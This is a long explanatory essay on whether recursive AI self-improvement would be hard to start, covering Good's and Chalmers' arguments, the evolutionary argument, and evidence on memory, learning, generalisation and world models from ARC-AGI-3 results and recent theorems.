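# What intelligence requires, how evolution produced it, and whether that makes AI self-improvement hard to start

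## What would it mean for an AI system to start improving itself?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to make a better AI system, which then helps to make an even better one. The idea is nearly as old as AI research, but until recently it interested mostly futurists, a few philosophers and a few computer scientists. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, names four young companies that work on it and adds that the largest AI developers have it very much in mind.

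How hard it is for self-improvement to start depends on which abilities a system needs first and how hard those are to build. So far, only biological evolution has produced all of them from scratch, in humans, which is why biology is relevant to a question about software.

### From Good's machine to the seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in a 1965 article. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out the steps. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design one more intelligent than any they could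 design, including itself. The same reasoning applies to each machine after that.

The chain holds only under an assumption that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought this assumption was the most promising one for an opponent to challenge. If a 10% gain in intelligence led to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% in the one after, and so on, the gains would never stop, but together they would compound to only about 21%. The AI researcher J. S. Hall makes a related point. Even if people can, given time, build an artificial mind equal to their own, and this mind can build another of the same level, it does not follow that either of them can improve itself without limit.

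Good's argument also sets a very high starting point, since his machine must outdo the best human minds at everything before the process starts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed a much lower one, which he called a seed AI. *Seed AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, defines it as a general AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. It would probably begin with minimal intelligence and reach human level or beyond over many rounds. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) has a section on the idea. *Levels of organization in general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) proposes that a general mind consists of five levels (code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation) and argues that artificial minds could have basic advantages over evolved ones, especially in improving themselves.

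A seed AI raises the question of how little ability a system needs to start improving itself. Chalmers allowed that a system far below human level could in principle start the process, provided it could improve itself or design a better successor. He also pointed out that humans are the clearest example of a system that can do this, and that it is not obvious that less intelligent systems can. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) reports a more pessimistic objection from some critics, that only a more-than-human intelligence could start the process, which would make the idea a Catch-22.

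### Three senses of "start"

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. The philosopher Toby Ord applies it to cases where humans still do almost all the work as well as to cases where AI does all of it, and he includes gains that quickly fizzle out. Conitzer describes a working group at an AI safety meeting whose members soon found that they had to settle what they meant. Does it count if humans still carry out some of the steps? In that loose sense, he thinks, it seems to be happening already. People can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether self-improvement has started, so it helps to separate three events:

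- First improvement: a program makes one change to itself that raises its measured performance.
- Automated AI research: AI systems do most of the work of designing, training and testing their successors.
- Self-sustaining acceleration: AI progress speeds up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

An example from Yampolskiy shows how far apart the weakest and strongest of these are. An optimising compiler translates source code into machine instructions and arranges them to run fast. If it compiles its own source code, then in Yampolskiy's hypothetical figures the first pass might produce a compiler that is 20% faster, the second might add 3%, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. The program has made itself measurably faster, so it passes the test of first improvement. But the new compiler only applies the same techniques more quickly, so each pass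 yields less than the one before, and the process stops at a total gain of roughly 24%. To count as recursive improvement in Yampolskiy's sense, a system must also get better at improving itself.

Automated AI research is harder to define precisely, because "most of the work" is a matter of degree. In a small experiment as an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch, without detailed instructions. It did so without further help. When he asked it to improve the result, it tried and evaluated a range of changes, apparently with some success. The experiment shows that AI can now do many routine steps of this work without a person, although the model it trained was far weaker than the system itself, so it did not build its own successor.

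*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter threshold, "R&D automatability", which is reached when AI can autonomously make technical improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company could reach that point and still employ human researchers because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. The use of AI in research may therefore lag behind its abilities for some time.

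For self-sustaining acceleration the same economists give an exact condition. Let algorithmic efficiency stand for how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. The condition concerns what happens to the pace of new algorithmic discoveries when efficiency rises by 1% and outside inputs stay fixed. There are two routes. Past discoveries directly make the next ones easier or harder to find; call this effect *a*. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, by *b* per cent, and each 1% of added capability raises the pace of discovery by *c* per cent. Progress accelerates by itself when

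*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1.

Efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate if the total is exactly 1, and growth slows down if it is lower. Suppose *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8, which makes the total 0.8. AI contributes half of the feedback, but growth still slows down unless someone keeps adding researchers or computers.

A laboratory could therefore fully automate its research without causing an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against Good, because ideas may become harder to find, or another input, such as computing power for experiments, may become the bottleneck. They roughly estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining only if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of AI ability, raises research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents arrived, the increase per point has been around 9%. They think it has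 been rising, but stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

### The parts of a system and the five capacities

Most of the systems in the present debate are built around a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what precedes it. Training on huge amounts of text, followed by practice on set tasks, enables the model to answer questions, write code and work through problems. Training produces the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how it responds and usually stay the same while people use it. The context window is the limited stretch of text the model can take into account at one time, including its own earlier output. An agent harness is the ordinary software around the model. It feeds text to the model, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and repeats the cycle, so the model can carry out tasks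 that take many steps.

"Itself" can therefore refer to several things. An AI system may be able to rewrite its harness in minutes, but producing new weights for a leading model takes a long and expensive training run. Ord counts both editing a system's own files and building an entirely new system as self-improvement. He also lists early cases of AI contributing to AI research that fit neither description neatly. In 2022, for example, researchers used AI to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, which takes up much of a neural network's running time.

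Whatever the part under revision, five capacities bear on whether a system can make a useful change to it:

- Memory keeps information available for later use.
- Learning is a lasting change in what a system does as a result of experience.
- Generalisation is doing well on cases that differ from those the system has met before.
- World-modelling is the use of a world model, an internal representation from which a system can predict what would follow from an action.
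- Search is generating and comparing candidate actions, plans or designs before settling on one.

The self-compiling compiler has at most a narrow kind of search and very little of the other four. It doesn't record which changes helped, so its tenth pass follows the same rules as its first. A human engineer improving a program uses all five.

### The argument from evolution

Some researchers infer that building these capacities cannot be all that difficult, because evolution produced humans, who have them. This is the evolutionary argument. Moravec (1976) gave an early version in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He saw natural selection and engineering as the same kind of process. Both involve trying many possibilities, keeping the best and building large structures from smaller ones that already work. He argued that if nature contains a device, designing an equally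 good one cannot be impossibly hard.

Moravec compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Flight is extremely difficult without enough power for the weight, but once engineers had that power, they overtook the animals within a few decades. Moravec believed that AI likewise lacked computing power. He estimated that the computers of his day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. He thought the gap could close in ten years, with human equivalence perhaps by the next decade. It took far longer, and more than thirty years afterwards Chalmers acknowledged that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. The comparison with flight is good evidence that human-level AI can be built, but it doesn't help much in predicting when. It is also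 imperfect because flight evolved in several separate lineages, while human-level intelligence has appeared on Earth only once.

Chalmers reduced the argument to three lines, which in paraphrase run:

1. Evolution produced intelligence of human level.
2. If evolution did that, then people can produce AI of that level before long.
3. So, unless something prevents it, there will be such AI before long.

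He used "before long" to mean within centuries. Disasters, a decision not to build such systems, or active efforts to stop them might prevent it. He supported the second line by arguing that evolution works without foresight, whereas engineers have plenty and should be able to go much faster. He saw several ways to resist this. Evolution may have needed an immensely complicated history that nobody could reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck.

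Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two forms of this argument, which depend on different facts. One, which they call the argument from problem difficulty, holds that because a blind process produced intelligence, workable designs for it cannot be too hard to find, and engineers will probably find one by whatever method they choose. This form also needs the premise that what was manageable for natural selection is not extremely difficult for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom insist that support for this premise must come from something other than evolution's success. They add that anyone confident enough in the ingenuity of programmers does not need the evolutionary argument.

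The other form is the argument from evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate programs, vary them at random, test them and breed from the best. According to the argument, running such an algorithm on fast enough computers would repeat the work of natural selection on a human timescale. This method requires no insight into intelligence, but it needs a great deal of computing power, and one would have to calculate whether anyone will have enough.

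Both forms share the premise that human intelligence was, in Shulman and Bostrom's term, "non-hard" for evolution to produce. Our existence is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because every species able to ask the question will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. In one, many simple algorithms for intelligence exist and are easy to discover, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to the human brain, and most planets with life end up with something like us. In the other, workable algorithms are rare, there is no smooth path, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces intelligence like ours.

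Self-improvement, too, may be hard or easy to start. It may require many rare capacities, so that a system with most of them still cannot begin. We would then expect to find animals and programs that have most of these capacities but are stuck because they lack one more. Or the required capacities may be few and easily found, in which case a fairly crude initial system might be enough. The same capacities should then keep arising independently, and a program should not need much of each before it can make changes to itself that are worth keeping.

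## What do memory, learning and generalisation contribute?

A program that improves itself must carry something over from one attempt to the next. The self-compiling compiler carries over only its own faster code, which is one reason it stops improving so soon. How much more a system could achieve depends on what it can keep from its past and how much that helps with new cases.

### Memory

Working memory holds what a system needs for its current task, such as a phone number while someone dials it. Longer-term memory stores particular events and facts, such as what a colleague said last week. Skills differ from both because people can have them without being able to describe them. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle cannot say what they do to stay upright.

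Some of the best-known evidence that remembering events and learning skills are separate abilities comes from Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, in an operation for epilepsy in 1953. Afterwards he could hold a conversation but soon forgot it had happened. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days of practice, although he couldn't remember the previous days' sessions.

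In a language model, the context window is the working store. The harness can save text to files or a database and copy it back in later, which gives the system lasting records. The model's skills and most of its factual knowledge are in its fixed weights. Without saved records, a deployed model is much like Molaison, except that its skills don't improve with practice. It can repeat a failed experiment every day because it has no record of having tried it before.

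*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI systems on ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. One is long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Another is retrieval, which is how fluently and accurately a system recalls what it knows. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) breaks these scores down further. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on every part of storage. On retrieval, both scored 67 out of 100 for fluency and zero for avoiding invented answers. Both got full marks for holding text in working memory, but GPT-5 scored only 25 for images.

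How much a zero on one ability lowers the overall score depends on how the scores are combined. In a plain average of ten abilities, it lowers the result by at most ten points out of 100. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* also reports geometric means, which multiply scores instead of adding them, so a single zero brings the result down to almost nothing. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions should count as generally intelligent.

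These scores date from October 2025 and don't cover models released since then. They also depend on what counts as memory. A file of notes lets a system keep information between sessions, but Reynolds regards outside databases and very large context windows as ways to "fake persistence".

### Learning

A system can remember a mistake and still repeat it. Learning usually starts from a signal of success or failure, and the hard part is working out what to change in response. A chess player who resigns on move 40 may have gone wrong on move 12 and played well after that. Credit assignment means deciding which earlier steps or internal settings deserve credit or blame for a result.

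Neural networks use calculus to find how much to correct each weight. For example, a tiny model with two inputs might have weights of 2 and 1. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. For the inputs 3 and 1 it gives 7, but the right answer is 6. A small change to the first weight moves the output three times as far as the same change to the second, so the first weight gets three times the correction. Lowering the weights to 1.7 and 0.9 brings the output to exactly 6. Backpropagation, the standard method, works out such corrections for billions of weights across many layers.

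Sparse feedback makes this much harder. If a model works for hours and the only feedback is that it failed, there is no indication of which step caused the failure. Simple training methods penalise every step and rely on many repetitions to average out the resulting errors.

The same tiny model shows why it is difficult to keep learning. Before the correction, it also gave the right answer, 6, for the inputs 1 and 4, but now it gives 5.3. Both cases depend on the same two weights, and the correction was based on only one case. When new training badly damages old abilities in this way, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. The model is big enough to get both cases right, with weights of about 1.64 and 1.09, but to find those weights, training has to keep mixing the old case in with the new one. Developers of language models do this on a huge scale by shuffling their data together.

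In several experiments, researchers have tried to let a model keep learning once it is in use. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a system called SEAL writes its own training material, known as self-edits, and updates its weights on it. The researchers rewarded SEAL during training for self-edits that led to better answers. When they applied a series of edits, performance on the earlier tasks gradually declined. They had not trained SEAL to retain old knowledge, so such a system may be able to do better. *STABLE* (2025) builds on SEAL by adding a gate that tests each edit, then accepts, scales down or rejects it. This should limit the forgetting, although a strict gate will also keep out some of what the model ought to learn.

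*Nested Learning* (2025) changes the structure of the model instead. Its design, called Hope, has parts that update at different speeds, so some can learn from recent events while others retain older knowledge. The paper reports that this helps with both continual learning and picking up a task from the context window. A successor, *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026), also uses several timescales but doesn't update any weights. Each agent has a medium-term and a long-term store of past prompts and responses. At one setting, the system found a usable stored response for 47.7% of requests in a test of 310 prompts. Reusing responses saves computing power, but only when a new request resembles an old one.

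Test-time training has done better, partly because its goal is narrower. It adjusts a model's weights on the few examples that come with a puzzle, just before the model answers. The adjustment only has to work for that puzzle, so forgetting does little harm. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, describes the method as the breakthrough of the foundation's 2024 competition. It reached 53.5% on the private version of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a handful of coloured grids. The winning entry in 2020, which searched through combinations of hand-written operations, scored about 20%.

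### Generalisation

Almost every interesting task has too many possible cases for a system to encounter them all in advance and rely on memory alone. Suppose a system must answer yes or no to inputs of 100 bits, each 0 or 1. A table covering every input needs 2^100 entries, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Filling it in at a billion entries a second would take about 40 trillion years.

Now suppose the system's designer knows that the rule is a conjunction, meaning the answer is yes exactly when certain bits have certain values. For example, bit 4 might have to be 1 and bit 71 might have to be 0. Each bit must be 1, must be 0 or doesn't matter, so there are 3^100 possible rules, more than the number of inputs. Yet a couple of thousand examples are enough to find a good rule.

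To see why, call a rule bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of inputs wrong. The chance that a bad rule fits one random example is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it fits *m* independent examples is less than (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). If |H| is the number of possible rules, the chance that any bad rule fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−ε*m*). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

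*m* = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For 5% error at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05. The first logarithm is about 109.9 and the second about 3.0, which gives roughly 2,260 examples. The learner can easily find a rule that fits them by starting with all 200 possible conditions (each bit is 1, each bit is 0) and crossing out every condition that some "yes" example violates.

Under the stronger assumption that at most three bits matter, only about 1.3 million rules remain, and about 340 examples are enough. Without any assumption, there are 2^(2^100) possible rules, and the formula requires more examples than there are inputs.

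The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, makes this general. For any input the learner hasn't seen, exactly half of the conceivable rules that fit the examples so far give yes and half give no. Averaged over all those rules, every learning method gets 50% of unseen cases right, the same as tossing a coin. A method can do better only if the rules it favours are more common in the world than the other rules.

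General intelligence is possible despite the theorem because the world's rules are not a random pick from all conceivable ones. Objects persist, and what happened yesterday is a fair guide to today. A system that favours regularities of this sort can do well on an enormous range of tasks. Evolution supplied some of our prior assumptions about these regularities, while an AI system gets its assumptions from its design and training data. If the assumptions are wrong, more examples may not help. For instance, if a learner considers only conjunctions, but the true answer depends on whether the number of 1s is even, no rule it can choose will do noticeably better than a coin toss, however many examples it sees.

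Good built-in assumptions can replace a lot of training. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples, using built-in detectors for basic patterns to guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, with 30 seconds of processor time for each. The best language models exceed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, but running this program cost only a small fraction of a cent per puzzle.

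### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet based a definition of intelligence on this trade-off between assumptions and experience. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its initial knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation. By this definition, if two players start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, the one who needed less practice is more intelligent.

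Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose ARC-AGI-3 test, released in March 2026, applies the definition to unfamiliar games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and acts by pressing one of a few keys or clicking a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal. The games require only knowledge that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and can collide, and contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the test only if at least two of them had solved it completely.

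The score for each level is the ratio of the human baseline's action count to the system's, squared. If a strong human player finishes a level in 10 actions and an AI system needs 100, the system gets 1% for that level. This penalises blind trial and error. At launch, the best model scored 0.50%.

Six months later, models were close to the maximum score on the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%, in a column that mixes scores from the two harnesses.

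### How much of the gap is memory?

With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses a long history, which OpenAI calls compaction. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported scores in December that show the gap between the two has persisted in newer models. Those scores make up the last two rows below, and the other rows are from ARC Prize.

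| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort set to none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two headline figures for GPT-6 Astra come from different levels of reasoning effort, so the rows give a fairer comparison. At maximum effort the gap is 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter with reasoning effort set to none beat the Standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points. The weights are the same, so better stored skills cannot explain the difference.

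An earlier experiment suggests how it arises. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did so badly. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the direction of the result agrees with ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

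Most of the gap therefore seems to reflect memory, in the sense of access to earlier reasoning. Some of it may instead reflect unfamiliar conditions, because OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and the Standard harness discards it. A model with the Standard harness still has some memory because it can write notes, and its score partly measures how well it judges what will be useful later. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had listed memory among the abilities the new test would require. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all customers and objects only to software built for the test.

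Changing the harness doesn't always help. Before the launch, the foundation tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games. The model's score rose from zero to 97.1% on one game but stayed at zero on another.

The OpenAI result is encouraging for those who think the missing capacities won't be hard to build. Two settings that already existed in a commercial product tripled the score, without any new theory of memory. Preventing forgetting in the weights has been much harder, although researchers have known about the problem since the 1980s.

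### The dispute over sample efficiency

Whether these models now learn as efficiently as people depends on the measure. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected humans and AI to keep differing in action efficiency. But once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it generally needs about as few actions as a person.

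But an action count leaves out the training a model had before the game started. Leading language models train on trillions of words, whereas a child has heard perhaps 100 million by early adolescence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. One reply is that pretraining has to supply what people get from evolution as well as what they learn in childhood, so it shouldn't be compared with a single human lifetime. Sutskever granted that evolution might explain how well people see and move. He thought it a poor explanation for their ability in mathematics and programming, because people learn these from comparatively little practice even though they are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them.

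The games may also be partly familiar to the latest models. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could generate millions of puzzles similar to a public test and train on the solutions, so that a model needs little adaptation to solve the real ones. The foundation suspects that this happened with the two earlier tests, by accident or on purpose. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the standard ARC numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the test.

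The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a similar worry about Claude Opus 5, which raised the ARC-AGI-3 record to 30.2% in July 2026. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, the model improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

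The progress since March still counts, because the private games were designed to differ from the public ones and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them. But the test shows fast learning within a fairly narrow family of problems. ARC Prize doesn't claim that the model has human-level general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

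### Can notes replace learning on the job?

Patel argued in 2025 that continual learning, the ability to keep improving through use, is the main thing AI systems lack. A human employee is often not very useful at first and becomes valuable by building context and learning from small failures. A language model begins each session with the abilities it had on its first day. Patel compared relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away at the first mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. No notes would enable a beginner to play well straight away.

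Richard Sutton went further that year. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. He told Patel that language models learn to imitate what people have written, and that they don't learn from the results of their outputs during ordinary use. He expected systems that learn continually from experience to replace them. Sutskever pictured a future superintelligence as an extremely fast learner that, like a bright teenager, would go out and learn one job after another rather than start with every skill.

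One argument that a model's weights don't need to change is that the model can read a manual, a record of past failures and its own earlier reasoning in its context window before it acts, and it often behaves as if it had learned from them. People can also inspect notes, correct them and move them between models, and adding a note doesn't overwrite another skill. In *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, the software company Agno's own test on public ARC-AGI-3 games, agents can start with lessons from their earlier runs or with lessons that another model wrote. GPT-5.6 Sol reached a perfect score with notes from its own earlier runs. Since those notes came from playing the same games, this mostly shows that notes help a model when it repeats a task.

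Searchable records may avoid some of the limits of notes. Faisal reports that in the winning paper of the 2026 ARC Prize, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, a model could use code to search the complete history of what it had seen and done. The model doesn't have to guess in advance which details will matter.

On present evidence, notes and retained reasoning can stand in for learning over short periods. Each ARC-AGI-3 game is designed to take a person about 20 minutes at most, and success over 20 minutes is weak evidence about a job that takes a year to master. Over a year, the history outgrows any context window and each summary loses detail. Some of what an expert knows is also like Molaison's mirror drawing, a skill he gained through practice without any record he could consult. Patel's saxophone example is strongest for skills of this kind and weaker for programming and much other research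 work, where people can write down a large part of what they learn on the job.

Developers can also work around the problem more slowly, by training the next model on records of what the current one did. That training run can include both old and new material, which avoids much of the forgetting. The lessons reach the weights months later, and only in the new model.

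## What do world models and search contribute?

An engineer choosing between two changes to a program has to judge what each would do before making either. Records of past attempts help, but they don't cover a change nobody has tried. A world model can predict what such a change would do, and search uses the predictions to compare the options.

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) gives examples that range from video generators to learned simulators. It adds that even a policy, the rule by which a system picks its actions, can count as containing an implicit model. Whether a capable system must have a world model therefore depends partly on whether implicit models count.

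### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims to prove the statement in its title. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does. A good regulator, in their sense, is as successful as possible and no more complicated than necessary. Such a regulator always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. A heating controller, for example, might run at full power on cold days, at half power on mild days and not at all on hot days. Conant and Ashby counted this mapping from states to responses as a model of the system.

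However, the match can be trivial. If one setting is best in all weather, a heater with its dial glued at that setting also responds to each state in a fixed way, yet it contains no information about the weather. Even the better controller only lists what to do in each state and doesn't predict tomorrow's temperature. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, an online post, describes the result as worth knowing but criticises the 1970 paper for misleading claims and for not stating clearly what it shows.

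In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with apparently no model in them. They prove a different theorem, about how an observer can interpret a system that regulates successfully. The theorem can hold even if the system has no separate model inside it.

### Brooks's case against models

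The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought engineers should stop trying to build such models. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can look again doesn't need a stored copy of its surroundings, which may be out of date. He built robots from layers of simple behaviours that linked sensors to motors. In one robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places.

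Herbert, another robot from his laboratory, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something broke a beam between its fingers, and its arm drew back once the hand had closed. If a person put a can in its hand, the robot carried on as though it had found the can itself. It needed no record of where the can had come from.

Brooks also pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could see and move well, but language and reasoning followed quickly. He suspected that these later abilities were fairly simple once the earlier ones existed.

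His approach works best when the robot can sense the relevant facts directly and its mistakes do little harm. Looking again can't reveal a consequence that hasn't happened yet. For example, a laboratory deciding how to spend millions on a training run can't inspect the finished model first.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Two later theorems show what an agent must know, given what it can do. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that still makes good decisions after a wide range of changes to its environment. They assume that the agent knows which change has occurred, that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the decision doesn't alter the environment. They prove that in almost all such cases an observer can work out what causes what in the environment from the agent's decisions.

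Suppose an inspector must call each plant in a greenhouse healthy or diseased, and both mistakes are equally bad. A good inspector says "diseased" once the probability of disease passes one half. An experimenter now infects a fraction *q* of the plants and tells the inspector what *q* is. If the ordinary risk of disease is *p*, the total risk is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. The experimenter raises *q* until the inspector's answer changes. If it changes at 0.375, *p* is 0.2. If the experimenter first waters every plant from a certain pond and the answer then changes at about 0.167, *p* has risen to 0.4. The experimenter can therefore infer from the inspector's answers alone that the pond water doubles the risk.

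When the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may miss weak causes. A bigger limitation is that the proof assumes decisions leave the environment unchanged. This excludes most engineering, where each step changes the situation for the next, although Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can work without this assumption.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with sequences of actions. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent observes the state fully and does not act at random. Each goal is a chain of subgoals or a choice between such chains, and its depth is the length of the longest chain. The agent has a failure rate δ, meaning that on every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success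 is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

An observer can recover the model by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, suppose a robot succeeds in opening a door on 70% of its attempts. It must make ten attempts, and its first move commits it to either at most *r* successes or more than *r*. The robot should bet on "more than" when *r* is 2 and on "at most" when *r* is 9. A perfect agent switches to "at most" at *r* = 7, which suggests a success rate of about 70%. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a full table of estimated probabilities, which is a world model in the sense used here.

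If *P* is the true probability of a result, the error in the recovered value is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an outcome has even odds, a flawless agent with goals of depth 101 must have a model that estimates its probability to within 7 percentage points. A failure rate of 90% raises that limit to 22 points, but increasing the depth to 1,001 lowers it to 7 again. So an agent that can pursue very long goals must have an accurate model even if it often fails. The guarantee is weaker for rare events, because the error can be larger than the probability itself. For an outcome with a 1% chance, the flawless agent's model at depth 101 could be off by 1.4 points.

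The theorem does not apply to agents with only one-step goals. If turning the handle opens a door 70% of the time and pushing opens it 40% of the time, the agent should turn the handle, just as it should if the figures are 99% and 1%. It only needs to know which action is best, so its choices cannot reveal the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that this is true even of an agent that handles every one-step goal perfectly.

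They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

Work from 2026 removes several of the restrictions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. Nayebi's result in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires good performance only on average. He also shows that an agent needs memory when it can't observe everything relevant. If two histories lead to the same observation but call for different bets, an agent that can't remember which one occurred will get some of the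 bets wrong. Real agents are good at some goals and bad at others, and *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows how success on a limited set of goals can guarantee that the corresponding part of the model is accurate.

All these theorems concern information that an observer could extract from an agent's behaviour. They don't show that the agent uses a model to plan, since an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also meet their conditions. Brooks could therefore be right that engineers don't need to build an explicit model, but a system that reliably achieves long goals must still contain the information in some form.

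Richens and colleagues point out that training a general agent must be at least as hard as learning how its world works. But if training on varied goals produces a world model anyway, nobody has to invent world-modelling separately. They suggest that evolution might have produced world models through simple navigation tasks, without special pressure from complicated social lives.

### Do trained networks have coherent models?

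Accurate predictions are poor evidence of a coherent model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

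In one study, researchers trained networks to predict the next turn in directions for journeys through Manhattan. Almost all the predicted turns were legal. Two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination should allow the same continuations, but the networks often treated them differently. When the researchers drew a map from the routes one network produced, it contained impossible streets that passed over others.

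Detours exposed the problem in practice. A network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions 99% of the time, but only 69% of the time when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and 8% when they replaced 10%. A network trained on random wandering did far better, giving valid directions 74% of the time even when they replaced three quarters of its turns.

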